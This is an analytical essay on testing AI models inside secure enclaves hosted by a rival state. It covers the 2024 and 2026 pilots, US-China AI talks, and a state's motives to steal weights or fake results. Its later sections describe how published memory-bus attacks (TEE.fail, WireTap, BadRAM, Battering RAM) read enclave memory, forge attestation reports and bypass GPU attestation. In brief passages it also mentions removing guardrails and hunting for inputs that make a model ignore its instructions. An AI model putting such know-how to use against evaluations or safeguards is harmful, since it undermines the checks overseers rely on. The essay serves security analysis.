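# Stealing a model's weights or falsifying its test results: two aims of a state that hosts AI evaluation hardware

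## Testing a model in an enclave on another state's soil

An AI evaluation tests what a trained model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it will help a user plan a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon. Companies evaluate their own models before release, and several governments have set up institutes that also run evaluations. A secure enclave is a sealed region of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or tamper with its contents. States that distrust each other could use an enclave to test each other's models. One side would load its model, the other would load its test questions, and only the score would come out.

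The state that hosts the machine has physical control of it and can open the case. The host state might attack the hardware to copy the model, or to change the test result so that a dangerous model passes or a safe one fails. How serious either attack would be depends on what the enclave is for and how it works.

### Weights or test questions

A model like those behind today's chatbots consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Whoever has the weights can run the model. Some developers publish theirs, so anyone can download the model and test it in private. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights secret, and outsiders can only send the model questions over the internet and read its replies.

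An outsider who tests a closed model in this way also reveals the test to the owner, because the questions arrive in plain text on the owner's computers. The owner can then include them in the next model's training data, deliberately or carelessly, and that model scores well because it was trained on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models they examined, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that the resulting inflation of scores grows with the size of the model.

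Alternatively, the owner can hand over the weights. Owners of the most advanced models rarely agree to this, since the weights took an enormous investment to produce and may be dangerous in the wrong hands. Some evaluators do get direct access for special studies, such as reading a model's internal activity, but as far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has ever received a frontier model's weights in readable form just to keep a test secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), a statement from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes the same trade-off, in which either the evaluator risks exposing the questions or the owner risks exposing the weights.

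Companies have imperfectly filled the gap with contracts and promises not to keep logs. Rival states can rely less on such agreements because they have no court that both would trust to enforce them.

### How an enclave is meant to work

Anyone who runs a program on somebody else's computer risks the owner looking at the data, or running a different program and sending back a made-up answer. Confidentiality protects against the first risk and means that nobody outside the enclave can read what is in it. Stealing the weights violates confidentiality. Integrity means that the agreed program ran on the agreed model and tests, and that the evaluator received the true result, so falsifying the result violates integrity. Trask and colleagues call these two properties privacy and veracity.

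The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip at the factory. The chip uses them to derive a private key, called the attestation key, with which it can sign messages. The matching public key lets anyone check a signature but not produce one. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the public keys, so anyone, even in another country, can tell that a signature came from a genuine chip and not from a program imitating one.

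When an enclave starts, the chip makes a separate, temporary key, which it uses to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. If the design works, a technician who pulls out the memory modules and reads them finds only scrambled data.

Encryption does not help, however, if the program inside the enclave leaks the data or makes up the score. The machine therefore also computes a hash of each piece of software as it loads. A hash is a short number derived from the code, and any change to the code changes it. The firmware that starts the machine loads first, then the operating system, and eventually the application that runs the test. Each layer hashes the next before passing control to it, so none is skipped. Engineers call this process measurement.

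The chip then puts the measurements into a report and signs it, a process called attestation. The report also includes a random number that the party requesting it has just generated, so the host cannot replay an old report from an honest session. Finally, it includes a public key that the enclave generated when it started. Only that enclave can decrypt data encrypted with the key, so the host cannot show a genuine enclave's report and then have a different machine read the data.

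The model owner and the evaluator each check the report before sending any secrets, comparing its measurements with the values they expect. To work out those values, they need software with public source code that compiles to exactly the same file every time, so that either side can compile it and compute the fingerprint. Without such reproducible builds, as Trask and colleagues point out, a user learns that the enclave is running some fixed software but not which software. If everything matches, the owner sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, each through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The enclave runs the test, sends out the result and shuts down. If third parties have to rely on the result, the enclave can also sign the score with the private half of the key in its report, so that anyone with the report can check which software produced it.

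Attestation matters for both integrity and confidentiality. It identifies the program that produced the score. The owner also relies on the attestation report before releasing the weights, so a host that could forge a report could also attack their confidentiality. Forgery is a real concern because researchers have defeated enclaves with physical attacks.

In an AI evaluation, the owner's code for running the model contains trade secrets, and the evaluator's code for grading the answers may too, but neither side wants unknown code running next to its own secrets. PySyft, a software framework from the nonprofit OpenMined, partly solves this problem. Each side shows its code with the sensitive passages blacked out, and a checking tool confirms that those passages use only functions from an approved list. The list includes basic arithmetic on arrays of numbers, for example, but excludes anything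 that could send data out of the enclave. Both sides must approve before the code runs. These checks guard against leaks, but they do not show that the model in the enclave is the one the owner will later put into service, so an evaluator would need some other assurance of that.

The scheme also still depends on trust. Trask and colleagues say that its guarantees hold unless the owner of the machine and the manufacturer of the chip collude. The lowest layers of software come from the chip maker and are closed, so everyone else has to trust them. The paper calls a dishonest machine owner a "theoretical" problem, which is reasonable for the customers of a large cloud company, but rival states work on the assumption that the owner is dishonest. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, whose chips the published pilots used, are all American, so a Chinese host would probably get no help from them in attacking an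 American model. If a Chinese model were on a machine in the United States, however, the host and the manufacturer would be under the same government.

### Two pilots

OpenMined, Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models) and staff of the British government's AI Safety Institute ran the first trial in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the experiment, which was deliberately small. It used GPT-2, an old and freely available language model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset, CAMEL-bio, in place of the institute's secret tests. Each organisation kept its material on its own servers, and the enclave ran on a third machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

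A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and data, which had the right format but invented contents. Both organisations then reviewed the code, along with the rules on its inputs and outputs, and signed it. After that, the real model and data went into the enclave, and the result went to the researcher who had started the test. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the model and data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent nearly all the remaining time reading and agreeing.

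The trial therefore mainly tested the administrative process by which two organisations jointly approve a computation. Trask and colleagues say this was their subject, rather than whether attestation works. The model and the questions were both public, so nobody had anything to lose. OpenMined itself later wrote in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial missed the central milestone, which was for two organisations to trust an enclave with confidential material.

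In a pilot that Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026, two evaluators separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model whose weights Google keeps secret. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered hazards from chemical and biological weapons to self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government body, used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. The pilot was called "double-blind" because, according to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

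This is progress on the 2024 trial. Lawyers and security staff at a large AI company accepted the arrangement for a model it sells, and a government entrusted its unpublished questions to a foreign company's machine. But it was still an easy test, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge most of its limits. The enclave ran in Google's own cloud. Google's software for the model included proprietary parts, and rewriting these with open components would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders could not independently rebuild the operating system inside the enclave and compare fingerprints, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. Finally, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, so the evaluators had to trust Google for part of their protection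 against it.

Location matters even more in a test between states. In the pilot, Google hosted its own model, so the weights never left its infrastructure and the pilot gave no evidence on whether an enclave can protect weights from a hostile host. The 2024 trial used a neutral host, Microsoft. Neither machine belonged to a rival of the model owner, and neither write-up mentions an attempt to break in.

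It is also unclear how well this approach scales. The 2026 pilot ran on a single H100, while the largest models need many machines with encrypted links between them. In 2024, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of traffic between chips in a large cluster could reveal information about the model. Computing speed seems to be the smallest problem, since the enclave reduces performance by less than 5 per cent. According to both write-ups, the slow part was getting people to agree.

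### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China, which make the most powerful models, have begun to talk about AI risk. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the dialogue now existed. He said Washington had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry confirmed a first AI dialogue and placed it under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). At a summit in Washington that same week, the two leaders agreed to the dialogue, which the US calls the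 "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to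 keep humans in charge of military AI*). The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026).

The two governments can exchange best practices by describing their methods, without handing over a model or letting the other side test one. No public report suggests that either has offered to do more. No rival states are known to run enclave evaluations of each other's models.

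Mutual suspicion makes the step harder. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's, and said the Chinese government probably knew. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless. American officials who believe the accusation would presumably think first of theft if someone proposed sending weights to China. The hardware is also in dispute. In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent said Nvidia's H200 remained the best one Chinese buyers could get under licence.

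### State A and State B

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that test results will decide whether a company in State A may deploy its closed model. The test machine is in a data centre in State B, the host state. An evaluator supplies the tests. It could be State B's own AI institute or a body that the two states set up together.

The company in State A checks the attestation over the network and then sends its encrypted weights to a building that its staff may not be able to enter. State B controls the power supply and the cables, and its engineers can be alone with the machine for as long as they like. It can also switch the enclave off at any moment, which Trask and colleagues say is the only special privilege of whoever launches an enclave. Unlike in the two pilots, permission to release a model depends on the scores. What State B might want from the machine depends on whether the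 model inside is a rival's, as in this case, or its own.

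## What a host state stands to gain, by whose model it hosts

State B could host a rival's model, as in the example above, or one from its own companies. The two states might instead put the machine in a third country, or test a model whose weights anyone can download. The table shows what the host could gain in each case from copying the weights and from reporting a false result.

| The host houses | Gain from copying the weights | Gain from a false result |
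|---|---|---|
| A rival's closed model | The model's abilities, some months of lead, knowledge of its weaknesses | A false fail holds back the rival's model |
| Its own closed model, for a rival's tests | None | A false pass clears a model that did not meet the standard |
| A closed model from one of two other states | The same as with a rival's model, plus a copy it could sell | Either false result, in return for money or favours |
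| A model with public weights | None | A false pass for its own model, a false fail for a rival's |

### The four cases

If State B hosts State A's closed model, it could gain both from stealing the weights and from falsifying the test results. The two aims conflict slightly, because a falsified failure would lead the company in State A to demand an explanation, while to steal the weights State B would want the evaluation to look so ordinary that nobody examines the machine.

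State B may not need to attack the hardware to get a false fail. If its own AI institute supplies the questions, the institute can pick ones that almost any capable model would fail. The company can't see the questions, so it would struggle to show that they were unfair. Tampering with the machine makes more sense when a joint body writes the tests.

If State B hosts a model from one of its own companies and State A supplies the tests, State B has no reason to break into the enclave for the weights, since it can demand them from the company. It might try to read State A's test questions, but it would gain more by falsifying the results so that the model passes.

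How much State B wants a false pass depends partly on who would be harmed. When the test measures whether the model helps people break into computer networks, State B might accept the danger if it expects most of the victims to be abroad. If the test looks for signs that the model could escape human control, State B would be at least as exposed as anyone else, so faking a pass would be reckless. It might still fake one if it thought the evaluators exaggerated the danger, or if it feared falling behind more than it feared the model.

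State B also doesn't need a pass for a model it uses in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two jobs, confirming that a state's declared AI work follows the rules and finding out whether the state is hiding other work. A false pass helps only with declared models, which are mainly the ones a state wants to sell or use openly.

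A third state would also have reasons to cheat, even though it may have no competing model of its own and so looks like a natural compromise. It would have plenty of use for a copy of one rival's model, and it could sell the copy to the other. Either side could also offer the host government money, chips or military protection for the test result that side wanted, or bribe a few technicians without the government knowing. The third state would risk losing its position as a trusted host if caught, which might be enough to keep it honest if it earned a lot from the role. Baker and colleagues point to the alternative of building small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, which they list among the engineering work still to do.

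If the weights are public, an enclave protects only the test questions and the result. The evaluator then has little reason to use another state's machine, because it can download the model and test it at home. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It judged the model probably better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, though well behind the strongest closed American ones. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2 and ranked it first among open-weight models for hacking. Anyone who doubts one institute's result can ask another to test the same weights, although the company can't repeat a test whose questions remain secret.

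Leading American developers mostly keep their weights secret, while Chinese ones have usually published theirs. So an American company currently has much more to lose from theft in a Chinese data centre than a Chinese company does in an American one. This may change. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed.

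### What a copy is worth

With the weights, State B could run the model on its own machines as often as its supply of chips allowed. The company in State A could not close State B's account, see its queries or take the copy back. State B could also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people can remove the guardrails from open-weight models, and the same would be true of a stolen one.

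A copy would give State B a finished model, but not the knowledge to build the next one. The weights reveal the model's size and structure, but much less about the training data and methods. The copy would also lose value as better models appear, so its worth depends partly on how long State B would otherwise have waited for an equally good model.

Any state can download open-weight models, so their lag behind the leading model is a rough measure of what a host state would gain by stealing the leading model's weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The best open-weight model scored an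 average of 8 points below the leading model, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag favors the open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up when the older leader is not clearly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying the same correction to the four-month estimate would give a lag of seven or eight months.

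Open-weight models trail closed ones by a similar amount in hacking. A study from October 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, found a lag of six to seven months. AISI found four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. In another Epoch AI study, the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A state can download GLM-5.3, so stealing a closed model would gain it only the hacking ability that GLM-5.3 lacks, for about half a year.

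A stolen copy saves the thief the cost of catching up, so the owner's training bill is a poor guide to its value. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, although it labels that figure speculative. Its estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released almost six months later, is 5.8 × 10²⁴, or about an eleventh of that. The two models scored 150.0 and 148.2 on the index, a difference within the margin of error, so catching up seems to have cost far less than training GPT-5 did.

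But the lag probably understates what a host could gain. Epoch AI can only measure models that have enough public scores, and it notes that leading companies don't always release their strongest models. An evaluation used to decide whether a model may be deployed has to happen before deployment. The host would therefore be copying a model that nobody outside the company had used, and its lead would include the time between the test and the release. If the evaluators found the model dangerous and the company never released it, the host might have the only other copy.

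A copy would also let State B study the model for weaknesses. It could try millions of inputs in private until it found some that made the model reveal confidential documents or ignore its instructions, and then use those inputs against companies and government offices in State A that relied on the model. This knowledge would stay useful for as long as State A kept using the model, even if better models appeared elsewhere, and perhaps longer if the next version had the same flaws. Governments want this kind of information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials see even talks about AI safety as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

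### Other ways to get the model

State B would have less reason to attack the machine if it could get much the same thing more easily, for example by distillation. Distillation trains a different model on the original's outputs, without using its weights, so the new model learns only what the copier's questions brought out.

In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six firms of drawing billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. The firms are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and the models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The firms allegedly sent requests through many providers at once, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers,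 and used grey-market intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around American companies' bans on users in China. The agencies say this saved the firms time and money, and that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

China rejects all of this. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a common practice, including among American companies, and accused the United States of "double standards" and of seeking a monopoly. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China's progress came from its own technological strength.

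The advisory names specific models and firms, but some of its details are inconsistent. It dates one set of DeepSeek's activities to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek drew on. According to Epoch AI, those models came out in August and September 2025. This doesn't refute the general charge, and Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations. But it suggests some carelessness, and readers must take much of the advisory's evidence on trust.

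The accusation is also weaker evidence about the Chinese state than about Chinese companies. The agencies claim only that the government probably knew, not that it ordered anything. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) mentions more direct evidence, a July Reuters report that Chinese military researchers had used the outputs of leading American models to train Chinese systems. If that is right, part of the state wants these models' capabilities. But the report doesn't show that anyone in China has tried to take weights from an enclave.

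Distillation makes stolen weights less valuable, but it has limits. A company can only distil a model that it can query, so the method doesn't work on a model awaiting its first test. The model's owner can also make distillation harder. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) says that agencies advise companies to vary their models' answers, or to pass suspicious users to a weaker model without telling them. Neither limit applies to stolen weights. However, distilling a model requires no access to the hardware it runs on, and a state can leave the work to private firms and deny involvement.

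State B could also break into the developer's own network, which might give it every model the company had, including unfinished ones, and the training methods that the weights don't reveal. The AI security company Irregular describes a scale of five security levels from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Only the top two are meant to withstand highly sophisticated attackers such as nation-states, and RAND recommends them for models with dangerous capabilities. It strongly recommends using enclaves, where available, to reach those levels.

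If a company in State A falls short of those levels at home, sending the weights to State B adds less risk than it seems to, because State B may already be able to steal them from the company's own network. Once the company has secured that network, the machine in State B's data centre becomes the easier target.

### What a false result is worth

The value of a false result depends on how people respond to it. If the two states only publish the scores, a false fail might embarrass the company and drive away some customers, and a false pass might attract some. The company could publish its own tests in reply. The damage would probably not be enough to justify a difficult attack on a chip.

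The US-China talks have not even got that far. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the new dialogue has no means of verification or enforcement, and describes it as a way to reduce misunderstandings rather than arms control.

Governments can also act against a rival's model without a test. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a notice of 27 October that requires US civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them, for reasons that include supply chains and data security. A government that can do this does not need to falsify a failing test result to keep a foreign model out of its own offices. A false failing result is useful when it binds someone else, such as the rival's own government or a third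 country that accepts it.

MacCarthy proposes a rule that would make test scores matter much more. Authorised auditors would test every model for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and American cloud companies and download sites could host only those foreign open-weight models that passed. The rule would cover Chinese open-weight models, which an analyst he cites says account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. A false result could shut a model out of a large market overnight, or keep the market open to a model that should have failed. Anyone could still copy the weights, but that wouldn't help a company whose customers were no longer allowed to use them.

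The stakes are highest if failing a test bars deployment everywhere. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test new frontier models for how much they help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it and pass further tests before deploying the model on a large scale. By falsifying a fail, State B could make a company in State A spend months trying to fix a fault that didn't exist. Meanwhile, the company would lose sales, and State A's other industries would have to wait for the model. But unless the agreement also restricted work inside the company, its researchers could still use the model to build the next one.

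A false pass under the same rule would let State B's company deploy a model that should have stayed in the laboratory, while developers in State A still had to meet the standard. Baker and colleagues note that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could put them at a disadvantage. A false pass would leave State A limiting its AI alone without knowing it. If State A believes the pass, it also has a reason not to prepare for a dangerous model, for example by repairing the software that the model could attack. Without a test, it would probably have assumed that the model was dangerous and made those preparations.

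## What published hardware attacks give a host

State B's engineers would have to defeat the enclave to copy the weights from the machine or change the score it produces. Since December 2024, university researchers have published four ways of doing this by interfering with a machine's memory: BadRAM, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. BadRAM uses a doctored memory module, and the other three use an interposer, a small device placed between the memory and the processor.

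These attacks targeted the main enclave products for servers. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. An evaluation of a large model would normally use TDX or SEV-SNP. The table sorts the attacks by what a host would gain from them.

| What the host gets | Published attacks | What it helps the host do |
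|---|---|---|
| Readable memory | Battering RAM, on SGX; WireTap and TEE.fail, for small secrets such as keys | Steal the weights |
| Altered memory | BadRAM, Battering RAM | Falsify the result |
| An attestation key, or a false report without the key | WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM on Intel (key); BadRAM and Battering RAM on AMD (false report) | Both |

### Reading encrypted memory

The processor encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on AMD's design, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain that the encrypted result depends on the key, the data and the memory address. Including the address stops an attacker from moving encrypted blocks around. But the key stays the same for as long as the virtual machine runs, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes, a property called deterministic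 encryption. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) identifies this property as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

A program might write either "pass" or "fail" to a certain address. Someone watching the wires can't decrypt the data, but they can tell which word the program wrote if they know how each one looks when encrypted at that address. According to Intel, the WireTap researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, built a dictionary of such encrypted values with an interposer that only read traffic. The method needs data with few possible values, since the dictionary would otherwise take too long to compile.

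A host that can recognise repeated values in encrypted memory can recover some cryptographic keys. A key has too many possible values to list, but a signing program uses it a few bits at a time, and those bits determine which entry the program fetches from a small table. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recognised the encrypted entries and reconstructed an Intel key from a single signature.

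WireTap worked on SGX machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, which current servers use. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) covers the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6. AMD's Zen 5 processors have ciphertext hiding, which stops the host's software from reading even the encrypted bytes. It does not block a device attached to the memory wires, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a standard cryptography program inside an AMD virtual machine.

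A dictionary would be much less useful against the weights themselves. The processor encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, enough for eight weights in a common format, and eight weights can take more combinations of values than anyone could list. Still, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a 2024 attack called HyperTheft extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted memory. But a thief would do better to look for a key that unlocks the weights. Chuang and colleagues used a similar approach against Secret, a blockchain whose contracts run in SGX enclaves. They extracted one machine's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key that protects every contract on the network. They did this without the attestation key, so protecting that key alone would not be enough.

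The Battering RAM attack exposes memory more directly. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer that redirects memory addresses, so the processor treats protected memory as if the attacker were entitled to access it. Intel accepts that this lets an attacker read and write arbitrary SGX memory. The attack would reveal less on SEV-SNP, which gives each virtual machine its own key, because data decrypted with another machine's key is unintelligible.

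The chip makers chose deterministic encryption because it is faster and can cover more memory. Intel's earlier SGX, for personal computers, varied the encryption on every write and resisted attacks of this kind. Sakurai says Intel discontinued it partly because of its performance. Chuang and colleagues describe the switch to deterministic encryption as a way to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The weights of a large model would not fit into 512 megabytes, so returning to the earlier design would not help an AI evaluation.

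### Altering memory

Encryption keeps a host from reading memory but does not stop the host from overwriting it. Random bytes would decrypt to garbage and probably crash the program. The host gains more by recording the encrypted contents of an address and writing them back later, because they decrypt properly and the program continues with out-of-date data.

SEV-SNP defends against this with a table, kept by the processor, that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory and at what address the page should appear. The processor checks the table whenever a program uses the page. As Asad and colleagues put it, the virtual machine either reads the value it last wrote or gets an error. The table works only if two different addresses always lead to different places in memory.

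BadRAM breaks that assumption. A team from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham used about $10 of equipment to make a memory module misreport its size to the processor, according to SecurityWeek's *BadRAM Attack Uses $10 Equipment to Break AMD Processor Protections*. Some addresses then lead to the same place in memory as others, so the host can write to protected memory through an address that the table doesn't guard. In *When Memory Lies*, a talk on the attack, the researchers say they could corrupt or replay encrypted memory and fully compromise SEV-SNP's attestation. They did not need the attestation key, because AMD's chips store the encrypted record of what each virtual machine loaded in ordinary memory. A host that can restore old bytes can replace a tampered virtual machine's record with one from an untampered machine, and the chip will sign it.

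AMD responded by checking for duplicate addresses when the machine starts. The attestation report shows whether the machine completed this check, so a user can refuse machines that did not. Battering RAM gets around the check because its interposer behaves normally during startup and redirects addresses only afterwards. KU Leuven says the interposer costs less than 50 euros. According to the researchers' talk abstract, reposted by cysecstream (2026), they again obtained false reports on AMD machines, this time for virtual machines with backdoors.

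AMD's startup check stops BadRAM, and Battering RAM works only with DDR4 memory. Intel says that a stronger integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors helps against attacks that redirect addresses. So there is much less published evidence that a host can alter memory on an up-to-date DDR5 server than that it can read it. The integrity mode detects changes to memory, so it would not stop TEE.fail, which does not change memory.

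### Taking the attestation key

A host that has an attestation key may not need to alter memory. On Intel machines, the software that certifies attestation keys runs in an SGX enclave and uses ordinary memory, which an interposer can access. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certifying key from Intel machines that had the company's highest trust status, "UpToDate". With it they could certify their own signing keys and sign any report they liked, on any computer.

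An engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that relies on enclaves, reports in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that getting a signing key took under 45 minutes with WireTap and about 15 minutes with TEE.fail. The TEE.fail researchers then forged a TDX report with nonsense measurements, and Intel's verification procedure accepted it at the highest trust level.

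Reading memory mainly helps State B steal the weights, while altering it mainly helps State B falsify results. The attestation key helps with both, because State B can use it to forge a report that gets the weights released or makes a false score look credible. State B could extract a key in its own laboratory from a machine it had bought, without touching the evaluation machine.

AMD's design makes this harder because a small separate processor on the chip signs the reports, and its key doesn't pass through main memory. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists AMD attestation keys among those TEE.fail extracted, but the keys that Chuang and colleagues describe belonged to software inside the virtual machine. However, Asad and colleagues mention that other researchers extracted the secret behind AMD's attestation key from the first generation of SEV-SNP chips by combining several firmware flaws.

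### What happens to the GPU

Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100. The H100 has its own enclave mode, but that mode relies on an enclave in the main processor for attestation, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). A user therefore checks two reports, one from Intel or AMD for the main processor and one from Nvidia for the GPU.

Chuang and colleagues forged the Intel report and presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without enclave protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation. This worked because Nvidia's report doesn't identify the virtual machine that the GPU is serving, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, counts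 Nvidia among the three chip makers whose latest enclaves TEE.fail defeats. The researchers bypassed the GPU's protection without breaking it, but the company in State A would still see two valid reports while its model ran on an unprotected GPU.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs similarly depend on the main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a GPU that releases its session keys only after a chain of attestations, including Intel's, has been verified. A stolen Intel key would probably undermine that chain too.

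Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt the weights in their own memory. *CloakLM* (2026) says that neither Blackwell nor the H100's generation does, because encryption would slow every calculation too much, and that access rules decide which programs may read the weights. *Confidential LLM Inference* agrees about the H100 but says Blackwell encrypts its memory. If *CloakLM* is right, a host that could tap this memory would have no encryption to overcome. Tapping it would be difficult, however, because the memory sits in the same sealed package as the GPU, with no slot for an interposer. None of the four attacks reached it.

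### What the chip makers guarantee

These results contradict part of the case for double-blind evaluation. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider that physically inspected the memory "could not recover the data in plaintext", because the keys stay in dedicated hardware. That holds if a technician removes the memory modules and reads them, but the TEE.fail researchers recovered secrets by watching a running machine, without learning the memory key. Trask and colleagues used an Intel TDX machine, and TEE.fail works on every Intel processor that supports TDX, but their paper, published ten months after TEE.fail, doesn't discuss it.

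The omission matters little when Google hosts its own model, but much more in a data centre that belongs to State B.

The chip makers don't claim that their products withstand such attacks. Intel says the attacks fall outside what its memory encryption protects against, and that it made this clear in 2021. It did not plan to give WireTap or Battering RAM an entry in the public register of security flaws. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it will not provide a fix for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. It gave the same answer about attacks that redirect memory addresses. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't change the encryption in existing processors with an update. Machines already in use will therefore stay vulnerable until their owners replace them with ones of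 a better design.

Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP assumes that whoever runs the host's software may be hostile, but that whoever physically houses the machine will refrain from invasive attacks. In a commercial cloud these are usually the same company, which users distrust in one role and trust in the other. Asad and colleagues think TEE.fail and similar results confirm that physical attacks belong outside the guarantee. In an evaluation between rival states, the guarantee therefore doesn't cover the most likely attacker, the state that hosts the hardware.

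The low cost of the attacks matters little for State B. Chuang and colleagues' interposer setup cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate they cite of about $170,000, but a government could easily afford either. The low cost matters more in a third country, where a few bribed technicians might do the work. Asad and colleagues mention methods that need more skill and money, such as disturbing the chip's voltage or opening its package, and a government could try these too. The four published attacks are therefore a minimum estimate of what a state could do.

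### Vouching for the machine

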